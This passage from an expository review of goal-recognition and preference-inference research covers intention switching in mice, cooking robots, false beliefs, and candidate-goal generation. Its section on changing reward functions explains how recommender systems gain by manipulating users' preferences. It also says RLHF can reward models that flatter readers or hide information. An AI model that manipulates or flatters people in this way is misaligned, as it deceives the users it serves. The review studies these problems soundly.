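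Suppose the network gives a mouse a 70% chance of wanting water and a 30% chance of wanting to go home. The mouse then takes a turn that has a probability of 0.1 if it wants water and 0.6 if it wants to go home. Multiplying the two probabilities for each goal gives 0.07 for water and 0.18 for home, so the step counts 28% towards the water reward and 72% towards the home reward.

Sheng and colleagues prove that steps 2 and 3 separate exactly into independent problems, one for the network and one for each reward function. This makes the method fast. On the mouse data, it needed about 140 rounds, which took five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

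### Frustration and thirst

The first test used a simulated actor that can give up on reaching the far corner of a 5 by 5 grid. Each time the actor runs into a barrier, a hidden frustration counter goes up by one. The chance that it abandons the goal and heads back to the start is 0.15 times the counter, up to a limit of 0.9, so the chance is 15% after one barrier and 60% after four. HIQL can't represent this because its chance of switching doesn't build up from one barrier to the next.

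PRISM predicted the actor's moves best, with HIQL close behind, and its estimates of the current intention changed sharply after repeated collisions. The recovered rewards were less clear-cut. Sheng and colleagues measured how far the inferred value of each state was from the true value:

| Method | Error while pursuing the goal | Error after giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
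| Best method with one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but a method with a single reward function had a lower error on the first. Allowing for switches between intentions mainly helped with the second, which the single reward function left out.

The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze of 127 places for seven hours. One dead end supplied water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave. With three intentions, PRISM produced one reward function that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which the researchers called "exploring".

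They scored the methods by held-out log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each move in recordings not used to train it. Scores closer to zero are better. PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73, or typical probabilities of about 52% and 48% per move. PRISM with a single reward function scored −0.87, or about 42%. Allowing the mice's goals to change over time therefore made a bigger difference to the predictions than the choice between the two newest methods.

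The comparison may also make PRISM look better than it is. In this experiment, the network's input at each step included the action taken at that step. If the score uses the network's weights for the same step, as the formulas suggest, the model had some information about each move before predicting it.

A third test used videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The divisions are sensible, but grasping a cup and then carrying it are stages of one plan, much like the subgoals in Baker and colleagues' third experiment. PRISM can find where behaviour changes, but it doesn't determine whether the person switched goals or moved on to the next stage of the same plan.

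Researchers must also choose the number of intentions, which the data don't determine. On the mouse recordings, the score kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried. They used three because the maze had two obvious attractions and three allowed a comparison with SWIRL. For the robot arm, five or more intentions produced fragments too brief to name.

PRISM also needs the complete recording before it starts, so it can't follow someone live. Sheng and colleagues tried a version that could in principle work step by step. It predicted about as well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret.

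### A cook who changes recipes

A robot helping in a kitchen has to infer a person's goal before the recording is complete. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built one that takes turns cooking with a person and has to notice when the person switches to another dish. This is difficult because recipes overlap. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs the vegetables, so the robot has to decide which past actions count towards the new dish.

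The robot has a list of 30 recipes and a large sample of the possible ways to carry out each one. It keeps up to three candidate histories, each a set of past actions that could all belong to the same recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. If none of the histories still fits a recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then discards the person's past actions, starting with the most specialised, until the rest fit some recipe together with the latest action.

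In one trial with a physical robot, a person started making a berry smoothie by fetching berries and switching on the blender, but then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot inferred that the goal had changed to a fruit parfait and helped make it. A recursive Bayesian filter, which uses the same kind of predict-and-update calculation as the example with A and B, didn't recognise the new goal until the last step.

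That was a single demonstration, and the person was one of the researchers. The larger test simulated all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. Ghose and colleagues' method settled on the new recipe sooner than the filter and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated cooks made a mistake one time in ten. When the cooks never changed recipes, the two methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point.

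The better results may come partly from the robot's choice of jobs, not only from detecting the change. The robot deliberately did the jobs that many recipes share, which left the person with the more revealing ones, whereas the filter depended on revealing actions happening to occur. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The approach also depends on a preset list of recipes, with the usual drawback that the right one may be missing.

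A robot that models changing goals may still take actions it can't undo, even though it presumably should avoid them. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) tested this in simulated worlds of two or four locations. The robot helped a person whose goal moved around, and it could permanently remove routes between locations. When the simulated person acted randomly or only roughly optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took them when the person acted perfectly. These results may not carry over to larger, more realistic settings.

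### When the values themselves change

The mouse that leaves the water still values it. One reward function could describe the animal throughout if the state included its thirst, because water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and little to one that has just drunk. The cook who switched to a parfait may still like smoothies. Both actors have several standing goals and move between them.

Someone who gives up meat after visiting an abattoir, by contrast, now judges the same meal in the same circumstances by a different standard. A multi-intention method could represent this as one switch that never reverses, but it couldn't tell from a month of shopping whether the change was lasting or temporary. The clearest sign of a standing goal is that the person returns to it, so an observer can be more confident that the change is lasting the longer the person goes without returning to the old goal.

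*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at this problem in systems that learn from people's moral judgements. Someone who judges the same kind of case differently in a later session may have formed a better view after thinking it over, stopped paying attention to some of the information, or simply been inconsistent. The paper suggests weighting old and new answers differently if the change is legitimate, and using training methods that tolerate noise if it isn't a real change.

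The switching rate h can help an observer distinguish noise from a change in goals, because noise comes and goes while a change persists. It can't help the observer tell whether the change is legitimate, because a person who now skims every case may be just as consistent as one who has thought hard about them.

### Which version of the person counts?

Even an observer that knew exactly how someone's preferences had changed would have to decide which preferences to act on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Refusing would override her current wishes, but ordering the food would go against her earlier request, which she made because she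 expected this to happen.

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change. Each version of the person has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can influence which version comes next. Adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world, as with the mouse's thirst, doesn't resolve the disagreement between versions about what the machine should do, so somebody still has to choose which version's judgement counts.

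Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he would want it never to show them, even if he later came to believe them. If he did come to believe them, he would want it always to show them. No single course of action is best by both his original and his later preferences.

The equations don't determine which Bob is right. Most readers will side with the first, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks like an improvement. For instance, one could replace the conspiracy theories with maths lessons that a pupil dreads at first and later enjoys.

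### Why an observer that acts may change people

An observer that also acts may do better by changing a person's goals than by keeping up with them. Suppose Bob's system tries to maximise his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Showing him a first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, because he hates it. By the next round he is a believer, and each further theory adds 100. The total is zero after two rounds and 100 after three, so over any period longer than two rounds, converting him is better than leaving him alone and is the best policy.

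Nobody designed the system to manipulate Bob, but its actions affect his preferences, and some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, the best policy over a long enough period always includes changing the person. They argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement have this kind of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

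Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives. If Bob's system planned only one or two rounds ahead, converting him wouldn't be worthwhile. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube tried planning over longer periods partly to avoid this.

Another remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person started with, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Learning his preferences again every month wouldn't help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

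The second problem is that satisfying someone's present wishes may change those wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could encourage him, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

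Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find fault with all of them:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system turns Bob into a believer |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to their old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It can't help them to improve on that, and may still push Derek into poetry |
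| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | It may have almost nothing left to do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system still chooses clickbait |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every possible version, each of which must be at least as happy as if the system did nothing | In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes |

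The second row is relevant to language models. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them, so Carroll and colleagues liken the method to judging by the person's goals at the end. A model can do well by that standard if it flatters its readers or hides information from them.

These toy examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the machine knows every version of the person and how its actions affect them, which no observer of behaviour does. This strengthens the conclusion in one respect, because better inference wouldn't remove the disagreement between the two Bobs. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without settling which self counts. For example, a friend who knew both Alices would probably order the burger once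 and ask about it the next day.

### Limiting how far a system may move people

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later proposal, accepts that some influence on preferences is unavoidable and tries to limit it. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed under some baseline. At each moment it measures the distance between the two, for instance by comparing the probabilities of the person's choices in each case. A limit on the total distance over the whole period would stop a slow drift into conspiracy theories. A second limit, on how much the system may shift preferences in a single step, would stop a sudden conversion.

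This is more practical than requiring no influence at all, but distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A strict limit could stop a therapy program from helping a patient out of harmful habits of thought, while a loose one could allow some manipulation. The observer also needs to estimate how the person would have changed without the system, which it can't see because it only watches the person using it.

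Choosing a baseline again raises the question of whose standard applies. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. A pupil who comes to love algebra would then count as unduly influenced only if the program had changed them much more than a good tutor would have.

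## What if some actions, or the person's beliefs, cannot be seen?

When the father goes into the shop to buy flour for the birthday cake, an observer in the street can no longer see him and has to infer what he does inside. An observer that followed him in might still be puzzled, because there is a full bag of flour at home, which he may have forgotten about. If he picks self-raising flour for a recipe that needs plain, the observer may infer that he prefers self-raising, when in fact he does not distinguish between the two.

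These cases need different remedies. In the shop, the observer doesn't see some of the actor's actions. With the forgotten bag, the actor doesn't know the true state of the world. With the two kinds of flour, the actor and the observer use different concepts to describe the world.

### Missing steps

Recognisers that use a planner already tolerate gaps, since the observed actions only have to appear in a plan in the right order. But an observer who has seen three actions may not know whether the actor has taken three steps or thirty. Zhang and colleagues treat this separately in their hierarchical recogniser. For each plan, it considers every point the actor could have reached:

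P(observations | plan) = Σ P(t steps taken | plan) × P(observations | first t steps)

The sum runs over every number of steps t, from zero to the length of the plan. The first factor accounts for how far the actor has got, and the second for any steps the observer missed.

This calculation favours short plans. Suppose the observer misses nothing and sees two steps that begin both a four-step recipe and a nine-step one. If the actor is equally likely to have completed any number of a recipe's steps, from none to all, the chance of having completed exactly two is one in five for the short recipe and one in ten for the long one. The short recipe is therefore twice as likely if the two were equally likely beforehand.

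Missing early steps usually does less harm than missing late ones, because the late steps often imply the early ones. An observer who sees someone pouring tea can infer that water was boiled, but boiling water could be the start of a different task. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), a program picked the right one of eight household routines 67% of the time after the first quarter of an episode, and 81% after three quarters.

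Seeing the early actions matters more when the later ones don't imply them. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) gives the example of someone who drinks beer and later heads for the toilet. The beer makes that goal more likely, but no plan for reaching the toilet requires beer, so two planning-based methods gave it no weight and recognised the goal only shortly before the person got there. An observer that knew beer makes people need the toilet would lose a useful clue if it didn't see the person drinking.

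The effect of a missing action also depends on where it occurs. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses the term "critical decision points" for states in which different goals predict different actions. Missing one action at such a point can leave the observer less certain of the person's goal than missing ten actions in states where every goal predicts the same action.

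The absence of an action can also be evidence. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 extension of their earlier work, allows for actions that the observer is certain to see if they happen. If the shop's till records every sale and shows no flour, the father didn't buy any. Without such a guarantee, the observer can't tell whether an action didn't happen or was missed.

### Inferring a goal from one snapshot

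In the extreme case, the observer sees no actions, only a scene at one moment. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to infer a goal from such a scene. The observer has to consider where the person may have come from as well as where they may be going.

They assume that the snapshot was equally likely to come from any moment of the journey. If a 5-step walk and a 20-step walk both pass a newsagent, the snapshot has a one in five chance of showing the walker there on the short walk and a one in twenty chance on the long one. The assumption therefore favours short journeys, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues' formula favours short recipes.

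An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated whole journeys from possible starting points and threw away those that never passed through the observed scene. On a 7 by 7 grid with two entrances, it needed more than 300,000 journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues borrowed a better approach from computer graphics. Software that draws a three-dimensional scene traces rays of light backwards from the camera, because most of the light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera. Their program likewise starts from the observed scene:

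1. It simulates the rest of the journey, from the scene to a candidate goal.
2. It then works backwards from the scene, favouring earlier positions from which someone with that goal would probably have moved to the later one.
3. After each backward step, it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether the journey started there.
4. It weights the finished journey to correct for these choices, and gives short journeys more weight.

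Every simulated journey now passes through the scene, and ten journeys per goal were enough for results of similar quality. The tests used a simple grid, a maze with keys and locked doors, and a word puzzle in which a fire alarm interrupts someone stacking lettered blocks. In the maze, a person standing next to the green key probably wants the blue gem, because that key opens the way to it. In the puzzle, the program also inferred which blocks the person had already touched.

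The program's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 participants in all three settings. Compared with an estimate from 1,000 samples, the ten-sample estimate put about 5% of the probability on the wrong goals in the grid with any starting point, but 36% in the block puzzle. The older method put 98% on the wrong goals in the block puzzle. The new method has to score every candidate goal, so a long list of goals would slow it down.

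Other researchers have used single scenes to learn reward functions. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2019 method that assumed the person had acted for a fixed length of time and had just finished, and they say its results depended heavily on that length. Their own method handles journeys of any length, including unfinished ones, but it infers the person's goal rather than a full reward function.

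### The empty café

Filling in actions doesn't help when the actor is mistaken about the world. Suppose a woman walks up to a café that is empty because it is closed. She may want coffee and believe that it is open, or she may want something else, such as the bus that stops outside. Before she sets off, the observer considers all four combinations of want and belief equally likely. It also assumes that she goes there with probability 0.9 if that would serve her purpose as she sees it, and 0.1 if it wouldn't. Bayes' rule then gives:

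| She wants | She believes the café is | Chance of walking there | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Open | 0.9 | 32% |
| Coffee | Closed | 0.1 | 4% |
| The bus | Open | 0.9 | 32% |
| The bus | Closed | 0.9 | 32% |

The chance that she wants coffee is now 36%. An observer that assumed she knew the café was closed would have put it at 10%.

Next she reads the notice on the door and walks off towards another café. If someone who wants coffee would do this with probability 0.9, and someone who wants the bus with probability 0.1, the chance that she wanted coffee rises to 83%. The chance that she wanted coffee and had thought the café was open is 75%. The second action is so informative because the observer now knows what she believes.

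We can't separate her beliefs from her desires by observing the walk alone, because both affect it only through the expected benefit of going, which is the probability she gives to the café being open multiplied by what coffee is worth to her. If she is 90% sure it is open and coffee is worth 4, the benefit is 3.6. It is also 3.6 if she is 40% sure and coffee is worth 9. A Boltzmann actor would walk there equally often in both cases, so seeing the same walk a hundred times, with her beliefs unchanged, would not help us tell them apart.

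Further observations can help separate what a person believes from what she wants. If she can see from across the road that a café is open, we know she believes it is open, and how far she will walk to it shows how much she wants coffee. If she checks the opening hours on her phone first, she probably isn't sure. If she finds the door locked, what she does next shows her second choice.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) includes a test of this kind. An actor walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, passes an open Mexican one, goes far enough to see a Japanese one, and then returns to the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the actor probably likes Japanese food best and prefers Chinese to Mexican. The same walk shows no clear order of preference if the Japanese restaurant was open.

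### More than one explanation for the same walk

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control together. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The direct route passes a doughnut shop, so they may be avoiding temptation. The long route passes a noodle shop, so they may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. They may also just have walked inefficiently.

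The detour is good evidence that the person likes noodles if they firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it reveals nothing about that preference if they knew the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues found that people, like the program, offered a range of explanations when they saw only a few actions, and that the program's probabilities could predict how plausible people found each one. Reporting only the program's best guess would leave out the other plausible explanations.

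A long record of someone's behaviour can help reveal their beliefs if it shows a change. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to compare a pedestrian's usual destinations with their recent ones. Someone who often went to a particular café but has lately stopped may believe that it has closed. They may instead have stopped liking the coffee, but the simulated pedestrians had fixed preferences, so that possibility did not arise.

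Even so, the network was poor at identifying false beliefs. Each pedestrian wrongly believed that up to five of 24 places were closed, and the F1 score for identifying those places was 33%. The researchers had given the network the pedestrians' actual beliefs during training, which nobody could do for real pedestrians. A version with no belief component predicted destinations about as accurately. Accurate predictions of where people go are therefore weak evidence that a program has correctly inferred what they believe.

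### Recognising goals from belief states

Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 method models the actor's planning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The actor has a *belief state*, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world. After each observation, the actor updates the belief state with Bayes' rule and uses it to choose the next action.

In their main example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both, in three drawers. He overlooks an item one time in five even when it is in front of him. He starts with these beliefs:

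| | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Item B | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Going back would make no sense if he knew where everything was, but it does if he wants A and is unsure where it is. When he doesn't find A in drawer 1, there is still a 23% chance that it is there and he overlooked it, so he tries drawer 2. If that fails too, the chance that A is in drawer 1 rises to 60%, and he should look there again. Someone who wanted B would more likely have started with drawer 2 and gone on to drawer 3.

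The method raises the probability that he wants only A from 40% to 53%, and lowers the probability that he wants only B from 40% to 31%. The shift is modest because the observer may have missed some actions and doesn't know what the person saw in the drawers.

To calculate this, a planner works out the expected cost of reaching each goal from each belief state. The program then simulates many searches for each goal, with Boltzmann mistakes, and counts how many contain the observed actions in the right order:

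P(observations | goal) ≈ matching runs / all runs

The tests used up to 10,000 simulated runs per goal. In a simulated kitchen with ingredients hidden in cupboards, the method, given 30% of the actions, identified the right dish out of five 73% of the time and took about a minute and a half per case. If the observed behaviour is unusual, almost none of the simulated runs will match it, a weakness that Chandra and colleagues later avoided for snapshots.

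The basic method also assumes that the observer knows the actor's starting beliefs. Ramírez and Geffner suggest listing several possible starting beliefs and inferring a probability for each combination of goal and starting belief, as in the café table. They leave open what to do when the actor and the observer have different models of the world.

### A truck that wasn't there

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people infer beliefs and desires jointly. In one scenario, a hungry student leaves his office for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

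People judged that he wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck was there. They also thought he had expected to find one in the far spot. A recogniser that considered only the trucks present could not have reached this conclusion.

The researchers' model treats the actor as seeing, updating beliefs and then acting. For a single step it is

P(beliefs, desires, percepts | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × prior

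A *percept* is what the actor sees, which the model assumes is everything in the actor's line of sight. The prior covers the actor's desires, the actor's earlier beliefs and the situation. Each step of walking carries a small penalty, so the actor needs a reason to take a detour.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 such scenes and rated how much the student wanted each food and what he had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, the viewers couldn't see the food carts and had to infer where each one was from how the actor searched. They knew that the actor liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. If the actor looked at the north spot, then the west spot, and came back north, people inferred that B was in the north and A was in the west but closed.

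The researchers compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the actor knew the true state of the world, one made walking free, and one used only cues from the actor's movements. These are the correlations with people's judgements:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
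| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, which supports inferring beliefs and desires together. The movement cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, but they needed ten weights fitted to the answers and did much worse on the other two tasks.

The 0.91 correlation for desires comes mostly from differences between types of scene. The 73 scenes fell into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no correlation with people's ratings, though its predictions about beliefs still had some.

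Chandra and colleagues later applied their snapshot method to the same campus. If a single frame shows the student beside the wall and heading back towards the Korean truck, the program infers that he has seen both spots and likes Mexican food best. If he is heading the other way, it infers that he probably doesn't know what is in the far spot and dislikes Korean food. The researchers didn't compare these inferences with people's judgements.

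### Only what the person could have seen

An observer often knows things that the actor doesn't, and must not attribute that knowledge to the actor. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, give a program a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. If someone searched a place without success, that counts as evidence against an object being there, while any place they never looked in stays unknown to them.

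The test used 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place, and the object is then moved, whether or not the character is watching. When the character didn't see the move, the program without the separate records answered 22% of questions about the character's beliefs correctly. In all 78 of its mistakes, it gave the object's real location. With the records, it got 99% right. Both versions always tracked the object's real location correctly.

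The stories came with information about who had access to each event, which an observer in a real kitchen would have to work out. The benchmark *SpatialToM* (November 2026) tests this step by requiring a program to use a person's direction of travel, the time elapsed and the distances involved to infer which places they could have reached and inspected.

People don't always notice what they could have seen. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a system that passively monitored a person in a household and inferred their beliefs fairly accurately. But the experiment assumed that the person perceived everything perfectly, whereas people can look straight at their keys without noticing them. Ramírez and Geffner's example of the man with the drawers is more realistic.

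A model can track a person's beliefs well and still infer their goals poorly. Liao and colleagues also used two-choice questions about people searching for things at home. On its own, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI language model, got 98% of the belief questions right but only 50% of the goal questions, which is no better than guessing. Adding their method raised the goal score to 91%. The method connects each action to what the person knew at the time, so searching the wrong cupboard can still be evidence of what they were looking for.

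### Standing in the bike lane

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes that the person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. But the person may see only a pavement and a road.

This differs from the café, where the woman has the same categories as the observer and is wrong about one fact. The person in the bike lane isn't using the category at all. The consequences for planning are similar, though, because in both cases the actor misjudges what an action will lead to. Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward function R together with the actor's own simplified picture of the world, T̃:

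P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise she can go through buildings. So she goes to the fast-food restaurant, and ordinary IRL infers that she prefers it.

They turned this into three mazes with pink and yellow goals. The actor could walk through some squares in the walls, which were a lighter blue. A simulated actor who preferred pink but treated every blue square as solid could reach the pink goal in only one maze, and went to yellow in the other two. Ordinary IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint method inferred a preference for pink, because the actor's mistake about the lighter squares could explain the two trips to yellow, but only a preference for pink could explain the other trip.

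In the same situation, 70% of 100 participants correctly said that the actor preferred pink. In the three easier situations, at least 98% identified the preferred goal. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with ordinary IRL's. Each correlation comes from only four situations, so the size of the difference means little, but ordinary IRL got the hard case wrong.

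The bigger limitation is that the researchers knew in advance which single distinction an actor might overlook. Outside a maze, an actor might overlook any of countless distinctions. The method also starts from the observer's own description of the world and considers simpler versions of it, so it would not help with an actor who draws a distinction the observer lacks, such as a baker who chooses between two flours that the observer treats as the same.

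### Adding what people say

A few words from a person can fill in information missing from their actions. If the woman at the café says "I thought they opened at eight", the observer has much less to guess.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, presents a model that combines evidence from actions and instructions. A person and a robot work together in a maze to help the person reach one of four gems. The person gives one instruction at the start, and an observer has to infer which gem the person wants.

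For each gem, the program plans what the pair should do and picks out the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. GPT-3 then estimates how probable the instruction would be as a request for those actions. The program multiplies that probability by the Boltzmann probabilities of the pair's moves, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that each gem is the goal.

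In one case, the person asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The green gem is within reach without help, and the red gem is closer to a red door, so the request suggests that the person wants the yellow or the blue gem before anyone has moved. The later moves show which one. Halfway through, people who saw the same moves without the instruction still thought the green gem was possible.

The experiment used 20 such scenes and 120 participants, half of whom saw the instructions. The model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.96 when both had the instructions, and at 0.93 when both had only the actions. These correlations are probably a little high, because Ying and colleagues chose the level of randomness in the actors' moves to fit the same judgements. They also wrote the instructions themselves, and every one was a sincere request for something useful.

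Speech outside the laboratory is less reliable. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed the magazine was in the cabinet, but she was probably misleading him if she believed it was on the table. Her words are the same in both cases, so the observer has to work out what she had seen before inferring from them what she wanted.

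## Where do the candidate goals come from, and can language models supply them?

An observer can work out whether Jessica was helping Kevin or misleading him only if it considers both possibilities. Most of the methods so far start with a list of candidate goals that a researcher wrote, and in tests the true goal is nearly always on that list. Nobody can guarantee that in a real kitchen. If the true goal is missing, Bayes' rule still produces probabilities that add up to 1, so the wrong goals share all of the probability.

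### Tea, coffee or noodles

Suppose the observer's list of possible goals is tea, coffee and instant noodles, and the observer considers them equally likely at first. Someone switches on the kettle, goes upstairs while it heats up, and comes back with a hot-water bottle to fill. The table below shows the probability the observer's model gives each step under each goal. The last column is for a goal that isn't on the observer's list yet.

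| Step | Tea | Coffee | Noodles | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on the kettle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Goes upstairs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Brings back a hot-water bottle | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Multiplying down the first three columns and scaling the results gives tea about 63%, coffee 25% and noodles 13%. Tea was at 45% before the hot-water bottle appeared. The bottle is the best evidence that the person wasn't making a drink, yet it made the observer more confident that they were making tea, because a bedtime tea drinker is slightly more likely than a coffee drinker to fetch one. Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between the three products, so the percentages would be the same if all three were a million times smaller.

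One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of goals. In the table, each of 20 possible actions is equally likely at every step under this option. If "something else" starts with a probability of 10% and each listed goal with 30%, its probability falls to 1.5% after the first step, because switching on a kettle is what a tea drinker would do. After the step with the bottle, it rises to 57%, and the probability of tea falls to 27%.

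But someone has to decide how likely each action is under an unknown goal. With 200 possible actions instead of 20, "something else" would get a probability of about 0.1%, and the observer would be as sure as before that the goal is tea. Even when the "something else" hypothesis works, it can't predict the person's next step.

The observer can also check how well its best explanation fits. If a typical step by a tea drinker has a probability of 0.3, three steps have a probability of about 0.027. If the goal was tea, the steps seen in the kitchen had a probability of 0.00002, more than a thousand times lower. A program could simulate many tea drinkers from its own model and count how many behave this oddly. If almost none do, the model is probably wrong, but the error may not be in the list of goals. Someone who wanted tea and picked up the bottle absent-mindedly would fail the same check.

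### Guessing words from a few letters

People don't seem to start with a complete list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied how people come up with possible goals while watching someone stack lettered blocks to spell a word. Earlier versions of the task gave observers 5 to 20 possible words. In this one, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 words, depending on the blocks.

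Their model adds a guessing step to Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the method for actors who plan only a little at a time. After each move, this step takes the letters the actor has just stacked and completes them into whole words, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. SIPS then checks these words against the moves by planning, as before, and keeps only a few.

For example, if the actor puts "i" on top of "nk", the model may guess "pink". If the actor then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" still fits the letters in the "ink" stack, but someone spelling it would probably not cover the letter they needed next. The planning step therefore makes "pink" much less likely.

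The weight of a new guess is

weight = P(word) × P(actions | word) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability that the guessing step would propose that word. Dividing by Q stops the model from counting an obvious guess twice. If the guessing step proposes "pink" nine times as often as another word, each copy of "pink" gets a ninth of the weight it would otherwise have.

A hundred people watched these scenes and typed their guesses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the models' guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full model did best when it kept only two guesses at a time, with an overlap of 0.35. Checking every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing without planning scored at most 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44, so people disagreed a good deal with each other.

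Those differences are small. Scenes like the "pink" example are better evidence, because there people were much more accurate than the model that only guessed. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, both people and the two-guess model tended to stick with it, a mistake that checking every word avoids.

Candidate goals are easy to generate by completing words, because letter statistics are simple to collect. In a kitchen, the equivalent knowledge would be what people do with boiling water. Language models have learned a lot of this kind of knowledge from text, and the researchers suggest extracting it from them.

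### Can a language model recognise a goal by itself?

Choosing a goal from a list is easier than thinking of one. Gusmão and colleagues, whose results for the landmark method appeared earlier, tested four language models on the easier task, using the same problems and giving them no examples or extra training. Each model received a description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. It had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and return the highest-scoring goal, or all of the top goals if there was a tie.

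An answer counted as correct if the returned set included the true goal, so a model that returned every candidate goal would always be right. The table therefore gives the average size of the returned set in brackets. Each problem had about 14.5 candidate goals on average.

| Share of actions seen | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Landmark method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% (4.9) | 47% (4.6) | 44% (4.1) | 45% (1.3) |
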